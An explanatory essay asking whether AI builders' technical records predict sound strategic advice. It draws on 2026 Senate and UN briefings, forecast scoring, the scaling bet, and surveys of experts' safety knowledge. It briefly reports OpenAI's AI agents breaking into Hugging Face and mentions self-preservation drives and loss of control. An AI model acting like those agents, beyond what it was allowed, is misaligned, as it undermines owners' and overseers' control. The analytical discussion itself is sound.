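# Does Technical Success in AI Predict Good Strategic Advice?

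## What technical skill and strategic judgement are, and what it takes for one to predict the other

In September 2026 several of the people who built modern artificial intelligence went to Washington and New York to advise governments about it. Senator Bernie Sanders called a private Senate briefing on the dangers of AI for 16 September. The invited speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research on neural networks underlies today's systems; the physicist Max Tegmark; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated a break-in that summer by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code (Stan, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, 2026). A week later the UN Security Council heard from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic; Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face; and Yoshua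 Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

When asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton answered "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026). Amodei asked for international agreements against using AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and channels for reporting serious accidents. Britain, France and China spoke in favour of stronger regulation, while the United States opposed any global regulatory body (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026).

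Few senators or ambassadors can check a claim about neural networks themselves, and many had rarely heard one. Earlier that month, a researcher leaving Anthropic had published a warning that alarmed Congress. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, thought it was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. According to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, House Speaker Mike Johnson, who argued against emergency rules, also wanted to hear from the industry and proposed that Congress meet with the top AI executives. Such listeners have to decide how much to rely on deference, which means adopting someone's view because of who holds it, without checking the reasons.

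A senator who followed the winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, would have received contradictory advice that week. Yann LeCun, another founder of the field, shared the 2018 award with Hinton and Bengio for the same body of work. On the day of the Senate briefing, he told students in Paris that he rejected the scenarios in which AI threatens human existence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he blames the Hugging Face break-in on badly designed test environments and considers such incidents entirely preventable.

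### Two abilities

A technical track record is a person's past success at building or explaining AI systems, as shown by papers, models, prizes and products. Strategic judgement is skill at predicting how AI will behave, predicting how the people and organisations around it will behave, and choosing actions that work in that setting. These people and organisations include rival companies, legislators, investors, armies and potential users.

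Technical skill is much easier to see than strategic judgement. Anyone can look up who won a prize or which company released a model, and other specialists have usually checked the work. Nobody keeps a similar public record of strategic judgement, so listeners judge it by a person's technical record instead. The distinction is somewhat less clear for company heads. This report counts a successful product as part of a technical track record, although selling one also requires understanding customers and competitors, which is closer to strategy.

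A domain expert is someone with recognised knowledge of the subject of a forecast, so who counts as one depends on the question. Hinton is a domain expert on how neural networks learn, but he is a well-informed outsider on how the Senate will vote or how quickly hospitals will buy software. The domain experts on those questions are political scientists and health economists.

### Four kinds of statement

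Remarks about the future of AI tend to run together claims that call for different knowledge.

A *capability forecast* is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Hinton relayed one at the Capitol. He said that estimates of the wait for superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) had fallen from thirty or fifty years to ten or twenty, and that many researchers now spoke of "only a few years". LeCun, by contrast, holds that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. These models learn essentially by predicting how a sequence of words continues. He favours a design of his own that builds an internal representation of its surroundings. Of the four kinds, capability forecasts are the closest to technical work, yet Hinton and LeCun, who won the same prize, still disagree about them.

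An *impact forecast* is a prediction of how people will adopt AI and what it will change, such as jobs, revenue or harm. Sanders opened an earlier panel by citing a projection from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the upheaval from AI might be ten times as large as the industrial revolution's and come ten times as fast (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*, 2026). Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four (cited in AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

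The same people can expect AI to reach a capability long before it has its full impact. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to deploy the machines, it was 2116. Differences in wording can move such estimates by ten to fifteen years, so neither date deserves much trust, but that effect is too small to explain a gap of 69 years.

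A *conduct forecast* is a prediction of what companies, governments or other actors will do. The Security Council heard two conflicting ones, both reported in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Amodei pledged that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe, which is also a forecast about his own firm. Bengio told the Council not to accept the companies' claim "that they are trapped in a race". That claim amounts to a forecast that no company will slow down while its rivals continue. Speaker Johnson was making a conduct forecast about China when he warned that emergency rules would lose the United States the race.

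*Strategic advice* is a recommendation to act, based on values and on forecasts of what each option would lead to. On 30 November, for example, Amodei urged Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train successors, so that AI would not begin improving itself beyond human control. He also wanted the government to have authority to halt work on any model too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

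Even very short advice depends on beliefs of all the other kinds. Hinton told reporters after his briefing, "We need to slow down." To accept that, a listener has to believe that AI will soon be capable enough to matter (capability), that it would do serious damage at the present pace (impact), and that companies will not slow down unprompted and foreign rivals would not simply take the lead if they did (conduct). The listener also has to think that the benefits of delay would outweigh its drawbacks. Hinton's research is most relevant to the belief about capability.

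### Scoring a forecast

When a forecaster states probabilities, others can check them against what happens. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, when a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80 percent chance, about 80 percent of them happen. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If half the events on a list happen, someone who answers "50 percent" to every question is perfectly calibrated, but their answers don't help anyone tell which events are more likely.

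The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also rewards people for committing themselves. For a stated probability *p* and an outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the score is

(*p* − *o*)²

averaged over all the questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who says 0.8 ten times and sees eight of the events occur averages (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. The person who always says 0.5 gets 0.25 whatever happens.

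Forecasters also can't improve their expected score by overstating or understating their confidence. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but announces *p*, their expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*.

Researchers who run forecasting tournaments use scores of this kind to identify superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy. A superforecaster may start out knowing little about a subject. Superforecasters earn the title through their scores, whereas domain experts are recognized as experts by other people in their field.

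Most of what AI leaders said in 2026 is too imprecise for this test. Amodei gave a one in four chance of things going "really, really badly", but he gave no date, and the phrase could cover many outcomes. If he had specified both and the deadline had passed without disaster, he would have scored 0.0625, and a rival who had said zero would have scored 0. Such a small difference on a single question could not show which of them understood the matter better. Measuring calibration takes dozens of questions with known answers, and Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of such resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of forecasting about advanced AI.

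### Why advice is harder to score

The merit of advice depends on what would have happened otherwise, which no one can observe. If Congress enacted Amodei's waiting period and no model escaped control, the wait might have prevented a disaster, or there might have been none to prevent. If Congress refused and nothing went wrong, the advice could still have been sound, just as buying fire insurance is sound even in a year without a fire.

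As Sarma and colleagues point out, a forecast that gives an event a 20 percent chance tells a decision-maker little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend conditional questions, such as how the forecast changes if a government invests or negotiates. An adviser who put the risk at one in ten with a waiting period and one in five without it would at least have shown the basis for the recommendation. But only the forecast for the option chosen could be checked against events, so it would take many such pairs to say much about the adviser's skill.

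Differences in values are a further difficulty that better data would not remove. Suppose two senators agree that the waiting period would cut the risk of a serious accident from 10 to 8 percent and delay a useful medicine by three months. One could vote for it and the other against it without either being mistaken about AI. In the RAND study, a government official and a venture capitalist similarly accept the same forecast but weigh security against innovation differently. So a listener might reasonably reject an adviser's advice even if all the adviser's forecasts were right.

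### What "predict" means here

Technical success predicts strategic judgement if good strategists are more common among technically successful advisers than among advisers in general. It doesn't have to cause good judgement or guarantee it. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is, as the number of times more common a piece of evidence, such as technical success, is among good strategists than among others.

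Suppose that 1,000 people advise governments on AI and that 100 of them, or 10 percent, are good strategists. In this invented example, 40 percent of the good strategists have outstanding technical records, as do 20 percent of the other 900, so the likelihood ratio is 2. A government that picks at random from the 220 people with outstanding records (40 good strategists and 180 others) has about an 18 percent chance of getting a good strategist. If the shares were 50 percent and 10 percent, the ratio would be 5, the counts would be 50 and 90, and the chance would rise to about 36 percent.

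Bayes' rule gives the same results in one step, by multiplying the starting odds by the ratio. Odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9 (2 chances in 11) if the ratio is 2, and 5 to 9 (5 chances in 14) if it is 5. A ratio of 1 would leave the chance at 10 percent. The ratio would have to be 9 for the technically excellent adviser to have an even chance of being a good strategist.

A ratio of 2 could satisfy both an admirer and a sceptic, because the credential nearly doubles the chance of good advice but still leaves the odds at 9 to 2 against. The ratio also depends on the comparison group. It is probably high for a distinguished researcher compared with the general public, most of whom have never had reason to study AI. It would presumably be lower compared with diplomats, economists and forecasters who have followed AI for years, and these are the people a legislature might otherwise call.

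A credential cannot help a listener choose between rival advisers who all hold it. The Turing Award is equally good evidence for trusting Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, so a senator deciding which of them to believe has to rely on something else, such as their arguments or their past predictions.

The dispute over AI leaders' advice is largely about the size of this ratio and whether the same ratio applies to all four kinds of statement. Nanda's *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes* puts the ratio on the low side. A career spent building neural networks could be strong evidence for someone's capability forecasts, weaker evidence for their impact forecasts, and almost no evidence for their view of what Beijing or a rival company will do. In that case, a senator would have good reason to listen to Hinton on how soon superintelligence might arrive, but would need other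 grounds for accepting his advice to slow down.

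## The view that those who build AI are its best strategic advisers

Some people would put the likelihood ratio far higher than Nanda does, because they think the people who build AI understand best what governments and companies should do about it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took this position in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his estimate that "perhaps a few hundred people in the world" realised what was coming. Fortune (2025) adds that he placed most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, and counted himself among them.

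People defend this view with four arguments: that strategy depends on technical facts, that builders know things the public does not, that general reasoning ability helps with both technical and strategic work, and that some builders have already made strategic bets that succeeded.

### Technical facts, private knowledge and general ability

The argument from technical facts is that the best policy depends on how AI systems work, and builders know this better than anyone else. One example is alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. If larger models automatically had good values, governments would have less reason to slow development. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), that there was no guarantee of this. He argued that a model learns facts about the world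 by learning to predict text, but that prediction doesn't determine what the model should value.

Still, people who agree about the technology can disagree about strategy. In 2017 Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired the lawyer Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race. According to Hedley, in a New Yorker passage quoted by the blog Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. Both men worked at OpenAI, so a difference in technical information is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

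Private knowledge gives builders a clearer advantage, because they see results and plans before the public does, sometimes long before. In a note to his May 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen suggests assuming, as a rule of thumb, that a free service without a login is at least two years behind the best unpublished work, a paid service more than one year, and a newly released paper more than six months. By that rule, a senator who judges AI by a free chatbot would be judging old technology.

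A lead of a year or two is valuable for forecasting capabilities, but less so for predicting how customers and rivals will react, because nobody can observe those reactions in a laboratory beforehand. Gwern remarks in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a May 2022 follow-up with later notes, that no one inside or outside OpenAI realised how popular ChatGPT would become.

According to the argument from general ability, frontier research selects people who can reason about things nobody has yet seen, and strategy calls for the same talent. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, looked for a similar talent. He told TIME that he used to bring up artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can, to see how people reacted. Many thought such talk "completely bonkers", and he considered it important that a person could think comfortably beyond the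 current state of the art.

But able diplomats, judges and epidemiologists have this talent too, and they have spent their careers applying it to institutions. The argument therefore supports listening to clever people in general more than listening to AI builders in particular. Researchers have used studies of expert leaders to investigate how far such ability carries over from one field to another.

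### The bet on scaling

The remaining argument is that some builders backed an unpopular idea early and turned out to be right, so their judgement should serve them well again. In an essay copied on Longterm Wiki, Aschenbrenner writes of these early believers: "They were scoffed at, but all they did was trust the trendlines."

The idea was that neural networks would keep improving if people simply made them larger and trained them on more data with more computing power. A neural network contains many numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text.

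Gwern explains how such a dull exercise might produce intelligence. At first a model can reduce its loss by learning which letters are common, and later by learning words and grammar. The remaining errors are rarer and harder to eliminate, such as predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer. To eliminate them, the model must acquire something close to an understanding of the world.

Loss falls along a regular curve. For OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, Gwern used the formula

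loss = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048)

where *C* is the amount of computation in training, measured in petaflop/s-days (one is a million billion operations per second, kept up for a day). GPT-3 took about 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of 1.73. With a thousand times more computation the loss would be about 1.24. In other words, every tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by roughly a tenth.

The formula does not show which abilities a model will have at a given loss. Amodei told Patel that researchers could sometimes predict the loss to several significant figures, but found it very hard to predict when a model would learn arithmetic or programming. He compared this to predicting the climate's averages but not the weather on a particular day. So the believers were betting both that the curve would continue and that a lower loss would bring broadly useful abilities.

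### Who predicted it, and when

Legg's early forecasts are among the best documented, because other people wrote them down at the time. In December 2009, the blogger Al Fin reported in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* that Legg expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent interval from 2018 to 2036. Growing computer power was central to his reasoning. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he gave a 10 percent chance by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. His central date had stayed about the same, but the late end of his range was considerably later.

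He also made a prediction that could be checked earlier. At the end of 2011 he predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play games, chat and control a robot arm, came fairly close in 2022, more than two years after his deadline.

Legg's main forecast looks much more plausible than it did in 2009, but it is too early to score it. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he still gives even odds for 2028, but now for "minimal AGI", which can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. He expects full AGI three to six years later.

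Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, dates his conviction that large networks could learn very complicated things to 2010 or 2011. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that he was persuaded when the researcher James Martens trained a network from scratch with ten layers, which was deep for the time.

Amodei came to the idea through experiments. His first job in AI, at the Chinese company Baidu, was to build the best speech recogniser he could. As he added layers, data and training time, it improved consistently. Shortly before OpenAI began, Sutskever told him that the models "just want to learn", which suggested that the pattern extended beyond speech. Over the following years Amodei saw it again in robotics and in the video game Dota.

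Amodei gave Patel a fuller account in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said he wrote a document in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", arguing that clever techniques matter little compared with about seven factors: raw computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep driving improvement, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations stable.

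Amodei was recalling this nine years later, and the dates don't quite fit. He also said that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the document, but OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018. He added that scaling was still "a 50/50 thing" to him in 2019. Gwern provides firmer evidence from 2020, when few companies had followed OpenAI's lead. He named Sutskever and Amodei as people who believed in scaling more strongly than their rivals did.

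Gwern did not work for an AI laboratory. He was highly sceptical of scaling when he first became interested in AI, between 2004 and 2010, and before GPT-3 he thought the gains might be fading by about 100 billion parameters. When GPT-3 passed that size without the gains fading, he publicly changed his mind and forecast that developers would go 100 to 1,000 times further. Two years later he reported that the trend still held. He had relied on published papers and samples of the models' writing, so seeing the trend in 2020 did not require a job at an AI company.

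### Builders who expected something else

Many of the doubters were distinguished technologists too. In 1999 Jim Gray, a Turing Award winner known for his work on databases, wrote that computer scientists were "missing something very fundamental" and that the software of the day was not on track to pass for human. Peter Norvig, who later co-wrote the standard AI textbook, had tried neural networks as a student after hearing Hinton speak in about 1981. On the first real problem, his network ran for two days without reaching an answer, and the students went back to other methods, which was reasonable given the evidence they had. Gwern estimates that a 2020 chip could have done the same computation in under a millisecond.

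By 2020 the evidence for scaling was stronger, but many builders were still unconvinced. According to Gwern, DeepMind thought researchers would have to discover the right algorithm for each brain function before scaling it up, while Google Brain concentrated on nearer-term products. Hage's *Scaling Hypothesis* relays an objection from François Chollet, then a Google researcher, that the world did not contain enough training data. A widely shared reaction to GPT-3 was titled "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper".

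This is a problem for anyone who cites scaling as a reason to trust builders as a group. Technical distinction could not settle the dispute over scaling in 2020, just as it cannot settle the one between Hinton and LeCun today. Gwern concluded more harshly that AI researchers had "no coherent model of how AI progress happens" and that their public comments on risk were meaningless. His essay is among the best evidence that a few builders had foresight, but he wrote part of it to attack the authority of the others.

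### Luck or foresight

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging from the winners because the losers are no longer visible. AI researchers have backed many approaches over the decades, so someone was likely to back the one that worked, even without unusual foresight. Those who did now run companies and explain in interviews why they chose it.

A correct bet is better evidence of insight when there were many plausible ways to be wrong. Suppose that 10 of 100 researchers understand why scaling will work and back it, while the other 90 choose at random among ten approaches. Nine of the 90 will back scaling by luck, so 10 of the 19 winners, or about 53 percent, will have had insight. If there were only two approaches, 45 would back scaling by luck, and 10 of the 55 winners, or about 18 percent, would have had insight.

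Amodei attributes his discovery partly to chance. He told Patel it was "almost like beginner's luck", because Baidu happened to give him a task with plenty of data and computing power. When Patel asked why he had generalised from speech while others had not, he said he didn't know and that his obsession "may just have been random". He also said he had been wrong about most things. In 2020, for example, he had wondered whether adding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, would be more efficient than continuing to make language models larger.

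The best reply is that several believers stated their case in advance and gave reasons. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, wrote in 1998 that AI had stalled for thirty years because researchers could not afford enough computing power. He expected affordable machines to reach the level of lizards and mice in the 2010s and of humans in the 2020s. Someone who had picked the right approach by luck would be unlikely to both explain the delay and predict its end. In the invented example, suppose all 10 insightful researchers had published the right reasons beforehand but only three of the nine lucky ones had. Then 10 of the 13 people who had published the right reasons, or 77 percent, would be insightful.

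This reply works better for Moravec and Legg, whose forecasts were on record, than for Sutskever and Amodei, whose early views are known mostly from later interviews. A complete test would also include equally well-reasoned forecasts from the same years that failed, but people rarely revisit those. Scoring many predictions by the same people, as Benjamin Todd has done for company leaders, protects against luck better than relying on a single famous success.

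Past success also does not settle what comes next, because the early believers now disagree. Amodei says that reinforcement learning now shows the same steady gains from scale. *An observation on self-play* recounts a December 2024 talk in which Sutskever said that the age of pre-training, the stage in which models learn from huge collections of text, had ended. Richard Sutton's well-known 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" has much the same message as Amodei's document, yet Patel describes Sutton as doubtful about large language models.

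### From capability to strategy

The prediction that larger models would work better is a capability forecast, but OpenAI's decision to act on it took strategic judgement. DeepMind had Google's money, while OpenAI was a nonprofit without a rich parent company, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing. Gwern pointed out that OpenAI had little to lose, since it could never have beaten DeepMind with DeepMind's own methods. It was therefore sensible to risk the organisation on a bet with even odds. A government deciding whether to slow AI down is in a different position, because a wrong choice either way could do great harm.

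Some builders also anticipated how other people would behave. In his 2011 interview, Legg warned that if companies or governments began to panic in secret, this might lead to "some kind of arms race". Amodei told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2017 that he feared a race in which companies neglected safety. Both warnings look accurate now and deserve some credit as forecasts of conduct, although neither man gave a date or a probability. Amodei proposed cooperation between laboratories as a remedy, but it did not prevent the race he feared.

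Conversely, Gwern was right about the technology and wrong about the companies. In 2020 he thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race, because OpenAI's rivals lacked "the courage of their convictions", but by May 2022 several had built comparable models. He then predicted that the largest firms would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use such models directly. ChatGPT came out that November, and Google responded by merging its two AI laboratories and ordering them to build a competitor. Gwern now calls this his "most important wrong prediction", but he doesn't feel bad about it, because he thinks such turning points are impossible to foresee. If he is right, technical insight doesn't help predict some of the events that matter most to a strategist.

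Aschenbrenner's essay depended heavily on forecasts of how people and institutions would behave. He predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a review of his predictions carried out largely by Anthropic's model Claude, appeared about 21 months later. A reader who commented on a version of the review titled *How did Leo do?* saw no evidence of the US-China arms race that the essay had described, and no state-sponsored theft of model secrets. This is one person's impression, and a successful theft might stay hidden. The reader also suggested that China might have found it cheaper to copy American models by training its own on their output, which would have made theft less necessary.

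On impact, Aschenbrenner's clearest miss was revenue, according to the same discussion. He had predicted that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the best figure in March was $60 billion. A commenter reasonably replied that an error of less than a factor of two, with three months still to go, was not bad.

The commentator Richard Hanania objects more broadly to an argument he has often heard, that people should take the AI industry's predictions seriously because it has been right about so much. He agrees that those who expected AI to improve very quickly were "clearly" correct, but he treats the claim that AI will transform the world as a separate prediction. He asks where the economic growth and job losses are if the systems are as good as their builders said they would be.

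## The view that technical success is weak evidence of strategic skill

Hanania distinguishes predicting what AI can do from predicting what it will change. Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made a related distinction between technical and strategic skill in 2025, using himself as the example. He works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. After his talks, people would ask him whether such research will help with alignment, or whether any of it matters if some companies ignore the problem. He was happy to answer, but he thought they took his answers "way too seriously".

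### How people find out that they are wrong

Nanda's main point is about feedback. Suppose an interpretability researcher believes that a certain group of artificial neurons makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The researcher can switch the group off and see whether the model still refuses, perhaps the same afternoon. After a few hundred such tests, a careless researcher has had many chances to notice that they are being careless.

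Nobody can run that kind of test on a waiting period for AI developers. Nanda writes that strategists have to extrapolate from past trends and draw analogies with things they understand better, and that they often can't tell whether the result is nonsense. He suspects that some researchers thrive on frequent feedback and do much worse without it, forming bad opinions about strategy and keeping them because they never see enough evidence to change their minds.

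Nanda offers this as an observation, without data, although psychologists have studied how feedback affects expertise. It also applies to nearly everyone, since diplomats and economists get no quick feedback about the long-term effects of AI either. So the lack of feedback mainly suggests that good strategists are rare in every profession. It makes a technical record weaker evidence of strategic skill only if researchers depend on feedback more than other advisers do. Nanda believes this is true of some researchers but doesn't show it. In an online discussion of the essay, he added that everyone is quite confused, and that the people who seem competent disagree too much to be very accurate.

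### What a strategist has to know

Strategy also takes knowledge that laboratories don't check for when they hire researchers to run experiments. Nanda's examples include whether a government will start a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, and how large an "alignment tax" (the extra cost of making a system safe) companies would accept. He also lists which companies can afford to reach AGI first, whether one will get there alone or several will arrive in stages, and whether the greatest danger comes from misuse, accidents or loss of control. He says that he wasn't selected for this knowledge either.

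The list begins with the capabilities and "psychology" of future AI. Nanda thus doubts that research selects people even for skill at capability forecasts.

He does think a strategist needs enough technical knowledge to notice when they are saying something deeply confused, or ready access to experts who will tell them. They should also have a sense of what a technique might eventually achieve and where it will fail. But they don't need to know all the recent papers, and skill at writing efficient code adds little except perhaps some intuition.

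If this is right, technical knowledge helps up to a threshold and much less beyond it. A Turing Award winner and a competent engineer are both well past the threshold, so the award would be weak evidence of which is the better strategist. This is a good reply to the claim that builders make the best strategists because policy depends on technical facts, since an adviser can ask someone for the facts. The reply is weaker when the knowledge is private, because an adviser whose experts all work outside the companies may be a year or two behind and may not know what to ask.

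Nanda grants that a research job gives people time to think about AGI around others who also think about it. Experienced researchers are therefore a sensible source on what the field believes. But he warns that people's opinions often reflect who they talk to most.

### Weak evidence or moderate evidence

Nanda calls a good research record "weak evidence" of strategic skill in his summary and "moderate evidence, but far from sufficient" in the body of the essay. He gives no numbers, so the two phrases may not conflict. In the earlier invented example, likelihood ratios of 2 and 5 gave 18 and 36 percent chances of finding a good strategist. People could reasonably call the evidence weak or moderate in either case, and it is far from sufficient in both.

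He regards ground-breaking research as better evidence, especially from someone who has done it more than once, because a single success could be luck. His example is Chris Olah's early work on circuits, which are groups of connected neurons that perform a recognisable task. But he says even such work shows that someone can pursue ambitious research goals, not necessarily that they can tell which goals will matter when AGI comes.

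A numerical example shows how much that reservation matters. Suppose that 40 of the 100 good strategists and 180 of the other 900 advisers have real research talent. Each talented person has a 50 percent chance of making a breakthrough, and everyone else has a 5 percent chance. On average, 23 good strategists and 126 others will make one, so 15 percent of the people with a breakthrough are good strategists. Among those who make two, the figure is 18 percent. A third or fourth breakthrough hardly changes it, because nearly everyone who makes two is talented, and only 40 of the 220 talented people, or 18 percent, are good strategists.

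Repeated success thus rules out luck, but it can't strengthen the link between research talent and strategy. It would be better evidence of strategic skill if ground-breaking research required strategic judgement, such as the ability to choose a problem years before anyone can tell whether it was worth choosing.

### What AI experts know about safety

Nobody seems to have tested researchers on Nanda's whole list, but there is some evidence on a related subject, the theory of AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10 percent of the 1,090 people Field emailed. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety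 researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the survey. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent in AI safety.

Respondents rated how well they knew eight terms, four from safety theory and four from ordinary machine learning. The table gives the share who had never heard of a term or had only heard of it.

| Term | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
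|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | supervising systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | designing AI to pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
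| Machine learning algorithms | methods by which computers learn from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome | 2% |
| Markov random fields | a way to represent how many variables depend on each other | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% |

Only 21 percent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Field's abstract gives this as the share who "had heard of" it, but in the detailed results 37 percent knew at least a little about it.

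Many of the experts had learned little safety theory. The share may be even higher among everyone invited to take the survey, because people interested in safety were probably more likely to reply. But the survey predates the public alarm of 2026, so more researchers may know the terms now.

Knowing a term is also a crude measure of knowing a subject. Most machine-learning researchers do empirical risk minimisation every day, yet 43 percent of the experts were unfamiliar with the name. Most of the sample barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51 percent agreed with a claim close to what it predicts, that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

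The people who knew the terms also tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a real but small negative correlation (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

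Causation could just as well run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents read a randomly assigned passage: a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one by the technologist Bill Joy, an extract from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a news article that did not mention extinction. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey. A few minutes of reading is a weak substitute for knowing a literature, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they had more information.

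Field's results support Nanda's claim that skill at machine learning doesn't by itself give someone the other knowledge, but they are much weaker evidence about judgement. Field didn't ask for forecasts that anyone could score later, and a person could know all four safety terms and still badly misjudge Congress or a rival company. Field also didn't survey the diplomats and economists a government might consult instead. They would presumably know even less about scalable oversight, so the survey can't show that builders are worse advisers than the alternatives.

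### From a working model to a changed workplace

Safety theory wouldn't help anyone predict how quickly hospitals will buy AI, either. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, the adoption of a product by a person or firm, and its spread through society. Each step has its own obstacles, and they expect the whole process to take decades.

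One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions in the tests relied partly on diagnoses doctors had already made. On a ward, such predictions would come too late to be useful.

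Technology that works can still take a long time to raise productivity. Electric generators had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Factory owners saw large gains only after they had rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Even a perfect understanding of generators would have given an engineer no special insight into those changes.

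Narayanan and Kapoor also write that the AI community "consistently overestimates the real-world impact of the technology" because it relies on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions researchers use to track progress. Such questions are easiest to write for tasks with clear answers. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, while much of a lawyer's work consists of things like preparing filings, where good lawyers disagree about what is best. In a December 2024 essay with Benedikt Ströbl, which the programmer Willison (2024) quotes on his blog, they called the link between greater capability and real-world usefulness "extremely weak". For instance, a food delivery app that worked only 80 percent of the time would be of little use.

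If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a technical record is poor evidence that someone can forecast AI's impact. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, which he has since withdrawn, fits their view, as an article in Prospect points out. But ChatGPT spread faster than anyone at OpenAI expected, so people who build AI can also underestimate how quickly it will be adopted. The heads of AI companies see what customers do with their products, which an academic can't. Narayanan and Kapoor attach no probabilities to their forecasts, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them either.

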